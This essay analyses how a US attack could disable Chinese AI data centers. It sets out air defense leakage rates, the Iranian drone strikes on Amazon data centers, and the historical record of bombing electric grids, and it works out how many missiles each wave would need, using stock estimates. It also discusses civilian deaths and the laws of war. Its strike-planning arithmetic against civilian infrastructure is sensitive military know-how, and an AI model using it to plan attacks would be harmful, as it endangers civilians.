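The table leaves out the approach flight. Israeli jets reached Iran's border by crossing Syria and Iraq, which could not stop them, and in 2024 they fired from there. Chinese fighters can attack tankers and radar aircraft about 1,000 kilometers out to sea. If an American aircraft is in danger from that point on, the contested part of a flight to Guizhou is about 1,600 kilometers long, three times the distance from the Iraqi border to Tehran.

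China's defenses are also larger and better than Iran's. CSIS counts at least 10 older S-200s and 32 S-300s among Iran's long-range systems. (The S-300 figure probably refers to launch vehicles Iran had before the 2024 strikes, since The War Zone refers to four complete systems.) China has many more long-range launchers, linked in a national network. Ifri says that even Russia's air defenses are "of an entirely different order of magnitude" from what the attackers faced over Iran, yet slow drones get through them. Russia has enough good batteries to make flying near them very dangerous, but too few to cover everything it owns.

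Israel achieved the best interception rates of these wars. In 2026 about 10 percent of the roughly 700 ballistic missiles that Iran fired at Israel got past its defenses, according to the Washington Examiner's *Lessons from the 40-day Iran war*. If China also let only 10 percent through, a single weapon's chance of idling a site in the thirty-site example would fall from 36 to about 7 percent. The attacker would then need 54 weapons per site instead of nine for the same result, or about 1,620 in all. But Israel had American help and some of the world's best missile defenses, and it had only a small country to protect. China could perhaps do as well around Beijing, but not around every computing hub.

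China's air defenses differ most from Iran's in their fighters. In June 2025, Iran's fighters stayed on the ground, and Israel could send drones to circle over the country looking for missile launchers. China's much larger and more modern fighter force would presumably fly, and could also protect the missile batteries while they move. An attacker would have to destroy many of the fighters, in the air or on their bases, before it could operate over China as Israel did over Iran.

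Any assessment of an attacker's bases has to account for retaliation against them. The United States attacked Iran from airfields and ships around the region. Iran damaged five tankers on the ground in Saudi Arabia, along with an E-3 radar aircraft, and it struck Amazon data centers in the Gulf. Breaking Defense reports that the United States moved carriers, stealth fighters and tankers back to Israel, Jordan and the Arabian Sea because of the threat, but could still strike targets across Iran from there. CSIS's *Renewed Iran War Would Test Diminished Interceptor Inventories* also finds that the Iranian attacks did not reduce American operations.

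China could do much more damage than Iran did. Task & Purpose cites war games by Mark Cancian of CSIS in which 90 percent of American aircraft losses in a war over Taiwan happened on the ground. Cancian notes that the aircraft Iran hit were parked wingtip to wingtip in the open, in spots American forces had used for decades. The United States also has few places to pull its fighters back to that are still within their reach of China's interior. War on the Rocks calls Iran the first enemy to keep up such a campaign against American airpower and predicts that others will follow.

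Israel needed less than four days to suppress Iran's air defenses in June 2025, but that was only the final stage. It had destroyed or damaged the best Iranian batteries eight months earlier and spent the time in between tracking the rest. Russia failed to suppress Ukraine's air defenses in 2022, when it had old information and Ukraine had warning. According to CSIS, Russia struck more than 75 percent of Ukraine's air defense sites in the first few days. But Ukraine had moved about 90 percent of its mobile systems out of danger in the hours before the attack, partly thanks to American warnings, and its network had partly recovered by the ninth day. China's launchers are mobile too, and its satellites would probably give it warning of a big American buildup.

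In the 2026 campaign, the United States struck more than 1,500 air defense targets in Iran. If China has four times as many (an invented ratio), the total would be 6,000, and at 300 to 500 targets a day, attackers would need 12 to 20 days to hit each one once, even if they hit nothing else. They could not start at that pace, because over Iran it depended on nearby bases and on bombers and fighters that could already fly overhead with cheap bombs. But attackers who wanted only to reach the hubs in Inner Mongolia would not need to hit every target. They could concentrate on the radars and batteries along the way and leave the rest of the system working.

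The number of data centers would pose little difficulty for an attacker. Thirty campuses with ten important buildings each come to 300 targets, about as many as were struck on a slow day of the Iran campaign. If American aircraft could fly over western China as freely as they flew over western Iran, they could hit every known large data center there within days.

### Prepared attacker or weak defender?

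On one reading, these wars show that modern air defenses let many attacks through when the attacker has prepared well. Israel defeated S-300s, which had worried Western air forces for decades, without losing a pilot. CSIS attributes the result to years of training, good intelligence, mixed groups of aircraft and surprise, as well as to Iran's weakness. The United States has most of these strengths on a larger scale. Russia, a powerful defender with thousands of interceptors, still can't protect all its refineries from drones that fly slower than a small passenger plane.

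On the other reading, Iran was close to an ideal target. It had old radars, no useful fighters and no ally willing to defend it, and Israeli agents had penetrated it thoroughly. The Cipher Brief argues that if breaking Iran's defenses took such a massive opening campaign, those of a rival close to America's strength would be far harder to break. It adds that the major powers will have studied the campaign and will probably strengthen their own defenses.

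The second reading is more convincing about aircraft. No stealth bomber has ever faced a working network of Chinese radars and fighters, so we can't infer from the Iranian campaigns how a B-2 or a B-21 would do against one. The first reading is more convincing about low-flying missiles, because both Iran and Russia had trouble with small, low targets, and China's ground radars would too. For a salvo of Tomahawks against the nearer western hubs, a leakage rate of 50 percent looks reasonable and perhaps a little low, at least on the first night.

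The attackers of Iran were also able to fight in stages, which the United States could not do against China. Israel hit Iran's S-300s in October 2024, and Iran had not repaired the damage when Israel attacked again in June 2025. A US strike on Chinese radars would start a war, so the United States could not expect China to wait months for the attack on its data centers.

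## What happens to a data center that is hit

In the thirty-site example, a weapon that got past the defenses had an 80 percent chance of idling its target. Most of the public evidence on whether a hit idles a data center comes from one case in March 2026, when Iranian drones damaged three data centers run by Amazon's cloud computing division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. The Nation Thailand's *AWS Bahrain data centre disrupted amid war-linked drone activity* reports that Reuters called the attack in the Emirates the first known case of military action disrupting a major American technology company's data center.

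### The attacks on Amazon

On March 1, the day after the United States and Israel began bombing Iran, one-way attack drones struck two data centers in the Emirates. According to an Amazon notice quoted in 404 Media's *Amazon data centers on fire after Iranian missile strikes on Dubai*, the impact at one of them started a fire, and the fire department shut off both the power and the backup generators while fighting it. Soon afterwards a drone came down near a data center in Bahrain and damaged it. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* says it is unclear whether the drone narrowly missed the data center or was aimed at something else. Amazon reported structural damage, disrupted power and, in some cases, water damage from the firefighting.

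Banking, payment and food delivery apps in the region stopped working. *Iran's revenge* (Chan, 2026) points out that the effects stayed local, while those of Amazon's worst software failures have spread around the world.

AWS divides its data centers into regions and each region into at least three "availability zones", which are physically separate but within 100 kilometers of each other. Its estimates of the repair time kept getting longer:

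| Date in 2026 | What the estimate covered | Amazon's estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| March 2, morning | One zone in Bahrain | Many hours |
| March 2, afternoon | The same zone | At least a day |
| March 3 | Both regions | "Prolonged" |
| April 30 | Both regions | Several months |
| September 15 | All of Bahrain and one Emirati zone | Data and resources held only there are lost |

The March estimates come from Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026), a copy of Amazon's notices. Amazon explained in them that it had to repair the buildings, cooling and power systems, coordinate with local authorities and make sure its staff would be safe.

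The attacks continued, and a second Bahraini zone failed in April, taking the whole region offline (Markovic 2026, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*). Amazon has promised its next update on Bahrain for early 2027, so the region will probably be down for at least eight months. In the Emirates, some customers' systems kept running throughout. Amazon is replacing equipment there but has given no reopening date.

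### Why the backups were not enough

Amazon designs its services so that if one data center fails, others in the same zone take over with little disruption. Mike Chapple, an IT professor quoted by Chan, warned that losing several could leave too little capacity for all the work. Suppose a region has three equal zones, each two-thirds full. If one fails, the other two have just enough room for its work, but if two fail, the third can handle only half the total. The drones disabled two of the three Emirati zones. The third kept running, but some of its services had trouble because they depended on systems in the damaged zones.

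This redundancy works well against independent failures. If each zone has a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing on a given day, the chance that two of three zones fail on the same day is about three in a million. But a country that can hit one zone can usually hit another less than 100 kilometers away on the same night. Amazon said the damage in Bahrain spread across several zones and was more than its design could withstand.

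Copies in another country would have survived. By September most customers had resumed operations elsewhere, using backups or data they could still reach, according to Amazon's notice in *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026). Others had kept everything in one place, sometimes for legal reasons. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* notes that customers can face heavy fines for backing up data abroad if data residency rules require them to keep it inside a country.

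### What is still unknown

Amazon has not published how many servers it lost, or how many held AI chips. It is also unclear how much of the final damage in Bahrain came from the drones in March. On July 21 Iran's Revolutionary Guard claimed that its cruise missiles had "destroyed" Amazon's main site there (Kamiar, 2026, *Iran's IRGC claims attack on Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain*). Amazon, Bahrain and the United States had not responded to the claim at the time.

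The military effect is unknown too. Iranian state television linked the attacks to the data centers' supposed support for enemy military and intelligence work. Just Security found no public information on whether any military used these sites or whether the attacks hindered military operations. Heavy American military use is unlikely because the Pentagon generally requires cloud contractors to keep its data inside the United States or on its own premises. The United States and Israel continued to hit hundreds of targets a day in Iran, so the attacks cannot have crippled their operations.

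All three data centers went at least partly out of service, one of them after a near miss. This is only weak evidence that 80 percent is too low, because the sample is only three buildings and Amazon had no reason to report drones that missed or did no harm. As far as anyone knows, these were also ordinary cloud data centers rather than AI data centers.

### Interrupted service, lost buildings and lost chips

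A service interruption can end before the data center is repaired if the work moves elsewhere. A customer with a recent copy of its data and access to enough free machines can be back within hours. Otherwise, it has to wait for the building to be repaired. In early March, Amazon's engineers were working on software fixes that would restore some services before the sites were repaired.

Losing a building takes longer to recover from, even if the chips inside survive. The owner has to replace the structure, power equipment and cooling. Amazon had not managed this in six months, though it was working in a war zone. Repairs should usually be quicker than building from scratch, because the land, permits and grid connection are already there. The owner could also move the surviving chips, but only to a site that can power and cool such dense racks. Many existing data centers would need an overhaul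 first, according to the Modern War Institute at West Point, the US Army's academy.

If the chips are destroyed, recovery depends on how fast the owner can get more. Chips and other computing hardware make up about two-thirds of the cost of a large AI data center, and the owner would have to compete with other buyers for replacements.

China's AI capacity grew by about 1,540 EFLOPS in the year to September 2026, or 128 a month, according to official figures. The larger of the two Inner Mongolian campuses that Epoch AI measured has about 123 EFLOPS. Replacing every chip there would therefore take roughly one month of China's new supply, provided that the government could redirect the chips and had somewhere to install them. Replacing half the country's AI chips would take about ten months of supply. These are peacetime rates, and China gets many of its chips by smuggling, so a war that disrupted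 shipping could make replacement much slower.

### Cloud data centers and AI training campuses

Cloud data centers are larger than conventional ones but much smaller than the biggest AI campuses. A training cluster can have more than 100,000 GPUs, according to the Modern War Institute. The Intercept describes an $11 billion Amazon site in Indiana with 500,000 chips, some of which Anthropic used to build its Claude models.

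Cloud companies spread their zones out, whereas the buildings on a training campus are close together so that the chips can exchange data quickly. OpenAI's Texas campus would fit into a square less than two kilometers on a side. Being compact makes a campus easier to find and hit, but also easier to defend with a single air defense battery.

Training runs tolerate interruption better than cloud services such as banking apps, which fail their users within seconds of losing their servers. No users are waiting on a training run, so a week without power delays it by about a week, plus the time needed to redo any work done since the model was last saved. The developer can keep another copy of the model on a different continent, although each copy gives spies another opportunity to steal it.

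A campus can keep training after losing some of its buildings, just as a run spread over several sites can survive the loss of one site. If an attacker destroys one of ten equal buildings, engineers can restart the run at 90 percent of its former speed, and training there ends only if all ten are lost.

In the thirty-site example, if every site has ten buildings and each building needs nine weapons, the total rises from 270 weapons to 2,700, and the chance of destroying all 300 buildings is still under 1 percent. A total of 2,700 is about three-quarters of all the JASSMs the US Air Force had received by the end of 2022. An attacker whose aircraft could fly freely overhead, as over much of Iran, would not need such expensive weapons, but one firing missiles from a distance would.

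Fewer hits might idle a campus temporarily. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) notes that losing power or cooling equipment can take a large cluster offline. Such an attack would cause weeks or months of delay but leave most of the chips intact, and the attacker would have to strike again after repairs.

The Modern War Institute warns that megacampuses concentrate enormous economic and military value in a handful of fixed sites. This is true in the sense that an attacker has fewer places to reach. The institute also thinks that a location inside the United States or China gives a data center some protection from all but the most aggressive attacks.

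### Protecting the sites

Data centers already have guards, fences and cameras, but companies chose these to keep out intruders. Brookings lists reinforced construction, underground halls, jamming against drones, and air defenses as possible additions. It calls these "available but costly" and doubts they would reliably stop a sustained swarm of cheap drones or protect the power supply. The Emirates is considering underground data centers, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*.

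The main objection to burying a data center is the time it takes, which Hendrycks and colleagues put at three to five times that of ordinary construction. If the cost of delay that Phillips-Robins and colleagues calculated scales up evenly with size, a gigawatt site loses $5.5 billion for each year. Burying a site that would normally take two years to build would add at least four years and cost $22 billion in delay alone, half of what Epoch AI says a gigawatt data center normally costs. The record for the largest site has been doubling every ten months, so after four more years at that rate it would be nearly thirty times as high. (The trend will probably slow, but a developer in a race still wouldn't want to wait.)

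Reinforcing an ordinary building should cause less delay, but it would also provide less protection, since walls that stop a small drone may not stop a Tomahawk missile. Even a well-protected hall needs electricity and cooling. Hardening is therefore better at saving the chips than at keeping them running, which may be worth it when the chips are the most expensive part.

Spare capacity costs less when a company has many sites. To survive the loss of one of three equal sites, a company needs 50 percent more capacity than it uses, but with eleven equal sites it needs only 10 percent more. For a gigawatt of work, that 10 percent would cost about $4.4 billion at Epoch AI's prices. With customers queuing for AI chips, most companies would probably use the extra chips every day and drop less urgent jobs after an attack. Amazon, which plans to invest $220 billion in 2026, mostly in new infrastructure,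 is in a good position to do this.

Local air defense looks affordable compared with the data center it would protect. If a battery and its missiles cost $1 billion (a hypothetical price), they would add about 2 percent to the cost of a gigawatt campus. If the battery stopped half the weapons that reached the campus, an attacker would need roughly twice as many. Availability is probably a bigger obstacle than money. Companies can't simply buy missile batteries, so the government would have to provide them and their crews, and it also has bases and cities to defend.

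American companies could also keep their most valuable work out of exposed countries. Brookings notes that training can happen almost anywhere, while running finished models benefits from being near the users. A company could train its models in the United States and serve Gulf customers from data centers in the Gulf. Investors may already be more careful. OpenAI was supposed to take a fifth of a five-gigawatt complex in the Emirates, but Tom's Hardware, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September 2026 that nobody had signed a lease. The war may be only one reason for this.

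## Cutting the power: the record of attacks on electric grids

An attacker that can't destroy a data center might instead strike the power plants and lines that supply it. Air forces have attacked power systems since the Second World War, so there is a record of how long the outages last, though mostly for factories, armies and households rather than data centers.

### Iraq, 1991

In the Gulf War, American aircraft flew 215 sorties against Iraq's power system, about 1 percent of the American total, according to *Strategic Attack of National Electrical Systems*, a thesis by an American air force officer (Griffith 1994). The attacks cut the country's generating capacity by 97 percent, from 9,500 megawatts to less than 300. This was easier because most of Iraq's power came from only 19 stations.

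Griffith had firsthand evidence of who still had electricity, because Iraq shot him down on his third mission and held him for 42 days. Most of the places he was taken in Baghdad were dark, but the military intelligence headquarters had light and heat every time he was there, and an intelligence service prison had its own generator and a working elevator.

Sources disagree on how quickly Iraq restored its electricity after the 1991 Gulf War. The Los Angeles Times' *Baghdad May Not Have Full Power for a Year* quoted an Iraqi engineer's wartime forecast that restoring the capital's power would take at least a year. A Harvard report, cited in *The 1991 Gulf War* (2016) on the blog Musings on Iraq, put generation at 20 to 25 percent of prewar capacity four months after the fighting. According to an American survey cited by Griffith, Iraq had restored electricity by that summer despite sanctions.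 The Harvard report and the survey may both be roughly right. Prewar demand peaked at a little over half of capacity, so a quarter of capacity would have met nearly half of the old peak. That would have been enough to give most places some power, but not to run heavy industry normally.

The planners wanted to paralyze Iraq's leaders rather than stop its factories, and the effect on industry is poorly documented. Civilians suffered severely because water purification and sewage treatment also stopped.

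### Serbia, 1999

On the night of May 2, 1999, during the Kosovo war, NATO aircraft scattered graphite filaments over Serbian power facilities. The filaments conduct electricity, so they shorted the lines without destroying the plants. NATO's spokesman, Jamie Shea, said the lights had gone out across 70 percent of the country and that the alliance could turn them off whenever it wanted.

NATO had to keep attacking the grid because Serbian crews cleared the filaments and restored most of the supply within about a day. It used the weapons again a few days later. Later in May it switched to ordinary bombs, which did more lasting damage and again left much of Serbia without power. Water pumps failed, and hospitals fell back on generators. Serbia's leader, Slobodan Milošević, accepted NATO's terms on June 3. Historians still disagree about why, since Russia had stopped backing him and he had reason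 to fear a ground invasion. The power cuts' effect on industry is hard to isolate because NATO was also bombing factories.

An attacker could use graphite weapons to cut a data center's power for a night, but would have to repeat the strikes nearly every day to cause a delay of several months.

### Ukraine since 2022

Russia began its campaign against Ukraine's grid on October 10, 2022. Ukraine's grid operator counted more than 1,200 missiles and drones aimed at the energy system that winter. By mid-November, almost half of the system was out of action, according to Ukraine's prime minister. On November 23 the attacks disconnected the nuclear plants and blacked out most of the country, but engineers reconnected the plants within days. By April 2023 Ukraine had enough electricity to export some.

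The next big wave of attacks concentrated on power stations, which take longer to repair. In the spring of 2024 Ukraine lost about nine gigawatts of generating capacity, half of its peak demand the previous winter. The government introduced rolling blackouts, and companies bought generators or imported electricity from the European Union. Firms that imported most of their power could get an exemption from the scheduled cuts, so some factories kept running while nearby homes had no electricity.

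Russia's current wave of attacks on Ukraine's grid started in late September 2026. Russia attacked energy facilities 128 times in the first full week of November (Myrnyi, 2026, *Russia launches 128 attacks on Ukraine's energy grid in a single week*), up from 94 the week before, according to the Ukrainian news digest h.ua (2026). The two-week total of 222 is slightly more than the number of American sorties against Iraqi power in the whole Gulf War, though the counts aren't quite comparable because the one for Ukraine includes oil and gas sites. The American sorties cut nearly all of Iraq's power, but much of Ukraine's grid is still working.

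Ukraine's grid is working badly, though. The attack on November 3, the year's largest on the energy system, hit a substation critical for a nuclear plant (Culverwell 2026, *Russia hits substation critical for nuclear power plant in biggest mass attack*) and left Kyiv without water (Mukhina 2026, *One of largest Russian attacks yet on Ukraine's energy system*). The next day the nuclear plant had to reduce its output, and by November 9 the government was limiting how much power industry could draw, h.ua reported. Some Kyiv households were without electricity for up to 20 hours, according to another h.ua digest. On November 13 parts of the country still had all-day blackouts (Zoria 2026, *Ukraine's grid operator kept all-day blackouts in parts of the country*).

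### Iran, 2026

Iran's grid took many hits in the spring war and recovered quickly, at least by its government's account. The Express Tribune's *Over 2,000 sites targeted in US-Israeli attacks on Iran's power infrastructure* (2026) quotes the deputy energy minister saying most outages ended in less than an hour. Iran Daily's *Ministry restores power, water services despite 1,050 strikes on grid* reported an earlier Iranian count that put the damage at $1 billion, and said every customer had power again.

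Power stations took longer to repair. The war heavily damaged more than 7,000 of Iran's roughly 100,000 megawatts of generating capacity, and crews had restored 2,500 by June 7, according to Anadolu Agency (2026). In August the energy minister put the loss lower, at 4,200 megawatts. The state's own plants were running again by then, but he expected the last private ones to return only by the following summer, Vesti.az (2026) reported. Although repairs to some plants were expected to take more than a year, most customers hardly noticed, because the lost plants were a small part of a large system. DW calculated that losing all of Damavand, one of the country's biggest plants, would remove only 3 to 4 percent of capacity.

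Iran International's *War damage adds new strain to Iran's blackout-prone power grid* (2026) cites a forecast by the Iranian parliament's research center that peak summer demand would exceed supply by 13,640 megawatts, or 17 percent of demand. But Iran had shortages long before the war. If 4,500 megawatts were still out at the peak, the attacks would account for about a third of the gap.

Iranian officials had good reason to understate the damage. The United States had also held back. President Trump was threatening to destroy Iran's power plants if it refused a deal, and that threat only worked while the plants were standing. When American strikes resumed in July, Iran's energy ministry acknowledged attacks on power infrastructure and asked people in the south to use less electricity, according to The New Indian Express's *Iran acknowledges 'attacks on power infrastructure', urges people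 to use less electricity* (2026). The Iranian case shows what a grid can absorb from a limited attack, but it is poor evidence about the effects of an all-out one.

### Griffith's case against bombing power stations

Griffith reviewed American planning and bombing from the 1930s to 1991 and found that planners repeatedly gave four reasons for attacking electric power: to break civilian morale, put pressure on leaders, hamper the armed forces, or slow war production. He thinks only slowing war production is a sound reason, and only in a long war of attrition against a country that gets no outside help.

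American bombers destroyed about 90 percent of North Korea's power supply in the Korean War and 85 to 90 percent of North Vietnam's in the Vietnam War. Neither government gave in. Both received more goods from their allies, and their leaders and soldiers, like Iraq's, got priority for the remaining electricity. Griffith blames planners who knew in detail where the power came from but very little about what would happen without it, and who assumed the enemy would not adapt. He concludes that the United States should stop attacking national power systems for the time being.

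Russia's campaign against Ukraine's grid has lasted about thirty-five times as long as the Gulf War, and so far it supports Griffith's argument. Ukraine's government hasn't surrendered, its army is still fighting, and its weapons production grew enormously during the blackouts. Ukraine also gets weapons, money and electricity from abroad, and Griffith would expect attacks on production to fail against a country with such outside support. The autumn of 2026 may be a harder test than the earlier winters, since the attacks are more frequent and the grid has less in reserve.

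Griffith's argument is about winning wars, however, and someone attacking AI data centers has a narrower aim. As a target, AI training resembles war production much more than morale. It uses a lot of electricity and takes months, and delay alone benefits the rival. Griffith's exception could therefore apply if the target country's power system is concentrated and poorly interconnected.

Griffith cites a 1992 estimate that destroying China's 100 largest power plants would have removed only a quarter of the country's generating capacity. China now has more than ten times as much capacity and many more long-distance transmission lines. Chinese companies can also rent chips abroad to replace computing they lose at home.

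### Why repair speed decides the result

If an attacker keeps disabling equipment at a steady pace, the amount out of service settles at

pace of attack × average repair time

Suppose an attacker disables five large transformers a week. If the defender can replace each one from a store of spares in two weeks, ten are out at any time, and the grid keeps working, though poorly. If the defender has to order new ones and wait two and a half years, about 650 will be out before the first replacement arrives, and the grid will probably collapse.

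In mid-2025, American buyers waited an average of 128 weeks, or about two and a half years, for a large power transformer, according to the consultancy Wood Mackenzie. The wait was somewhat longer for the kind that connects a power station to the grid. Manufacturers build these transformers to order, and the United States imports around four-fifths of them. China makes more transformers than any other country, so it should be able to replace damaged ones sooner, particularly if it stopped exporting.

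Spare equipment determines whether repairs take days or years. Iran Daily's *Electric utility* reports that Iran lost three very large transformers around Tehran in the June 2025 war and brought in replacements from other provinces, and that repairs took from a few hours to two days. Griffith mentions that American inspectors in Japan after 1945 were surprised by how much spare equipment the utilities kept. Ukraine has relied on help from abroad, including donated transformers. American utilities lend each other crews after hurricanes and share some spares, but they have never had to replace equipment across the country during a bombing campaign.

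A defender can also ration electricity. Wartime Japan set monthly quotas and banned elevators in buildings of fewer than five floors, and Germany sent engineers round its factories to save power. Such measures help the remaining supply cover the uses the government considers most important.

An attacker can counter repairs by striking again before they are finished. Mukhina's *Russia is trying to break Ukraine's power grid before winter* (2026) reports that Russia is doing this in Ukraine. Air raid warnings slow repairs even when nothing hits, because the crews have to take shelter. Russia is therefore raising both numbers in the formula at once. It can do this because it borders Ukraine and has large supplies of drones, advantages the United States would not have in a war over western China.

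### What a data center can do without the grid

During a blackout, batteries keep a data center running for the few minutes its diesel generators need to start, and the diesel tanks typically last a day or more. A generator burns roughly a quarter of a liter per kilowatt-hour, so a campus drawing one gigawatt would use about 6 million liters a day, or 170 tanker trucks. An average site in Epoch AI's data, at 160 megawatts, would need about 27 trucks a day. If the government gave it priority for fuel, the average site could perhaps run on diesel for weeks, but the gigawatt campus probably couldn't, especially since hospitals and water plants would need the same fuel.

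An on-site gas power plant keeps a data center running during a blackout as long as gas keeps arriving. Several of the largest American campuses have built or ordered such plants, mostly because the wait for a grid connection was too long. A regional blackout might only inconvenience them. But they depend on a pipeline, and some gas networks need electricity to run their compressors, so these campuses aren't fully independent of the grid.

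Without enough backup power, the pattern of the outages matters as much as their total length. With each unexpected cut, a training run loses the work done since the last save and the time needed to restart the cooling and thousands of machines. Suppose each cut wipes out half an hour of work and restarting takes an hour. These figures are invented, and a good team would do better. The table shows how much useful training time remains in a day with 12 hours of electricity.

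| Power cuts per day | Length of each | Useful training hours |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 12 hours | 10.5 |
| 3 | 4 hours | 7.5 |
| 6 | 2 hours | 3 |

Batteries and diesel generators remove most of this disadvantage because they cover short outages well. Scheduled cuts are also much less disruptive than unexpected ones, because engineers can save the model and shut down properly. Even in the worst case in the table, the run continues at an eighth of its normal speed.

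### Who depends more on the public grid?

China's largest AI sites probably depend more on the public grid than America's do. Power is plentiful in western China's computing hubs, so operators have had less reason to build their own gas plants. Some have contracts with wind and solar farms or direct lines to them, but they need batteries or the grid on windless nights.

However, China's AI industry uses a very small share of the country's electricity. If all of China's official AI capacity were as efficient as the two Inner Mongolian campuses, it would draw about 5 gigawatts before cooling, while the country uses around 1,100 gigawatts on average. The sites that Epoch AI tracks, most of them American, draw 15.7 gigawatts, and average American demand is around 480 gigawatts.

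If an attacker removed 90 percent of each country's power supply, as American bombers did in North Korea, China would have 110 gigawatts left and would need about 5 percent of that to keep every AI chip running. The United States would have 48 gigawatts left and would need about a third of that, less whatever the campuses generate for themselves. (This estimate treats all the sites Epoch AI tracks as American and ignores those it doesn't track.) China could therefore keep its AI sites running through a national power emergency without taking much electricity from other users, but the United States could not. These are national averages, and an attacker could cut off one region while the rest of the country had power to spare.

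Neither government would necessarily give data centers priority when power is short. China has shown that it can ration quickly and that industry doesn't always come first. When a drought emptied Sichuan's reservoirs in August 2022, the provincial government ordered factories to close for days so that homes would have power. In the United States, giving one campus a gigawatt would deprive a million homes of electricity. A president who believed that the AI project would decide the war might accept that. Otherwise, data centers would probably be among the first big users to lose power, because shutting them down wouldn't kill anyone.

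This makes the grid an odd target for an attacker who wants to stop AI in particular. They would have to black out whole regions to affect data centers, which have better backup power than almost any other user there. Hitting the power and cooling equipment on a data center campus would be more direct, but the weapons would have to reach the campus.

### Civilians and the law

Grid attacks do the most harm to people without generators. Griffith reports an estimate that 70,000 Iraqis died because of the loss of electricity in 1991, mainly from contaminated water, and other estimates that were higher. He thinks the real number was much lower, because the estimates came from a household survey rather than recorded cases and implied a death rate far above wartime Japan's. But he doesn't deny that many people died, and he regards the political damage to the United States as real whatever the number.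 *Health and Welfare in Iraq after the Gulf Crisis 1991*, by an international team that surveyed the country after the war, said Iraq desperately needed food, medicine, and spare parts for its power, water and sewage systems.

In Ukraine the attacks also affect people whose apartment buildings depend on electricity. ABC News' *Russian attacks on Ukraine's energy grid intensify ahead of winter* (2026) describes a woman who fears for her mother in one such building in Kyiv. Repair crews are also in danger. The Iranian deputy minister said that 12 power workers were killed in the spring.

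The laws of war allow an attack on a power station that makes an effective contribution to the enemy's military action, if destroying it brings a definite military advantage and the expected harm to civilians is not excessive compared with that advantage. These rules are in the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, to which China is a party. The United States is not a party but accepts the basic rules as binding, though it defines military targets more broadly to include industries that sustain the enemy's war effort.

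In 2024 the International Criminal Court issued arrest warrants for four senior Russians, including former defense minister Sergei Shoigu, over Russia's first winter of attacks on Ukraine's power grid. Neither the United States nor China is a member of the court. A United Nations commission has since described the attacks as deliberate state policy and linked them to crimes against humanity, according to h.ua.

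An American or Chinese attack on a grid to stop an AI project would be hard to defend under these rules. The attacker would have to show that the power plant, or the data center it supplied, was already contributing to military action, but preventive strikes are usually justified by what the AI might do later. The attacker would also have to weigh that future danger against the immediate loss of power to hospitals and water systems. A peacetime strike would first need a legal justification for using force at all. Some American technology companies have also signed contracts to buy power from nuclear plants, which have special protection under the Protocol because an attack could release radioactive material.

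## Whether missile stocks could sustain repeated strikes

An attacker that wants a lasting effect has to keep striking, and each strike uses missiles that take years to replace. The United States began 2026 with thousands of long-range cruise missiles and has since fired about a third of them at Iran.

### How many weapons one wave takes

A simple formula gives the requirement:

weapons needed = (sites × hits per site) ÷ (reliability × leakage rate × accuracy)

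Reliability is the share of weapons that launch and fly properly, and accuracy is the share that hit the right building among those that get past the defenses.

Suppose an attacker wants to strike 30 campuses and needs 16 hits on each, with missiles that are 90 percent reliable and 90 percent accurate. These numbers are all invented.

| Leakage rate | Weapons per site | Weapons for 30 sites |
| --- | --- | --- |
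| 80% | 25 | 740 |
| 50% | 40 | 1,190 |
| 20% | 99 | 2,960 |

The original thirty-site plan needed only 270 weapons because one success was enough to idle a site, whereas here the attacker is trying to wreck whole campuses. The attacker can learn the weapons' reliability fairly easily from test flights, but would learn the leakage rate, which changes the total by a factor of four in the table, only during the war.

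The formula also gives only the average number of hits. At 50 percent leakage, 40 weapons per site would produce an average of 16 hits, so many sites would get fewer. An attacker who wanted about a 90 percent chance of at least 16 hits at any given site would need 50 weapons there, or 1,500 across all sites.

### What the United States has left

The Pentagon keeps its missile stocks secret but publishes how many missiles it buys. CSIS's *Last Rounds?*, published around the April 2026 ceasefire with Iran, estimates stocks by adding up about twenty years of deliveries, then subtracting 5 percent for training and testing and the missiles American forces reportedly fired. Small Wars Journal gives prewar totals of about 3,100 Tomahawks and 4,400 JASSMs. In the 39 days before the ceasefire, American forces fired more than 1,000 Tomahawks and about 1,100 JASSMs. Some strikes resumed afterwards,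 and CSIS's *Six Reasons Why the United States Is Low on Munitions* later estimated that American forces had used about a third of each stock.

| Weapon | Stock before the wars | Used | Left, before new deliveries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tomahawk | 3,100 | about a third | 2,100 |
| JASSM, all versions | 4,400 | about a third | 2,900 |
| JASSM-ER only | 2,300 | at least 1,100 | at most 1,200 |
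| Massive Ordnance Penetrator | 20 | 14 | 6 |

The JASSM total overstates how many missiles could reach China's interior, because it includes the original version, whose range is too short. The figure of 2,300 for the extended-range JASSM-ER comes from an unnamed source in a Bloomberg report that Fortune (2026) carried in April. The same source said the Pentagon was moving so many to the Middle East and Britain that only about 425 would remain for the rest of the world. At 50 percent leakage, 425 missiles would be enough for ten of the thirty campuses. The Pentagon has presumably moved some of the others back since then.

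The combined stock of Tomahawks and JASSM-ERs is about 3,300 missiles. One wave against thirty campuses would use more than a third of them if 50 percent got through defenses, and nine-tenths if only 20 percent did. Even these estimates are optimistic for the attacker, since neither missile can reach the farthest hubs from a safe distance.

The hypersonic stock is tiny. Arms Control Today reports that each Dark Eagle battery is supposed to have eight missiles ready to fire and eight spares, so the single fielded battery would have 16 if it is fully stocked. The Navy plans to buy 59 of its version through fiscal 2031. If defenses could intercept none of them, about 48 would hit, enough for three campuses at 16 hits each. But 16 hits might be far too few with this weapon. Army officers told the defense secretary in December 2025 that Dark Eagle's warhead weighs under 30 pounds, compared with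 around 1,000 for a Tomahawk's. The missile's speed adds a lot of force, but probably over a small area.

The main American weapon against buried data centers is the Massive Ordnance Penetrator, the bomb that B-2s dropped on Iran in June 2025. Defence Industry Europe's *U.S. Department of War signs $61.5 million Boeing contract* (2026) cites unofficial reports of about 20 in stock before that raid, which used 14 on two sites. If those reports are right, the Air Force had too few left to repeat the raid. The replacement contract runs to May 2030, and HigherGov, a database of government contracts, lists 27 tail kits under it, enough for about four more sites at the rate used on Iran. China is not known to have buried any large AI data center, so this shortage matters mostly if China starts burying them.

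### How fast factories could replace them

In the original thirty-site example, the defender repaired or opened ten sites every six months. Striking those twenty sites a year with 16 hits each would take about 790 weapons annually at 50 percent leakage and nearly 2,000 at 20 percent, in addition to those used in the opening wave.

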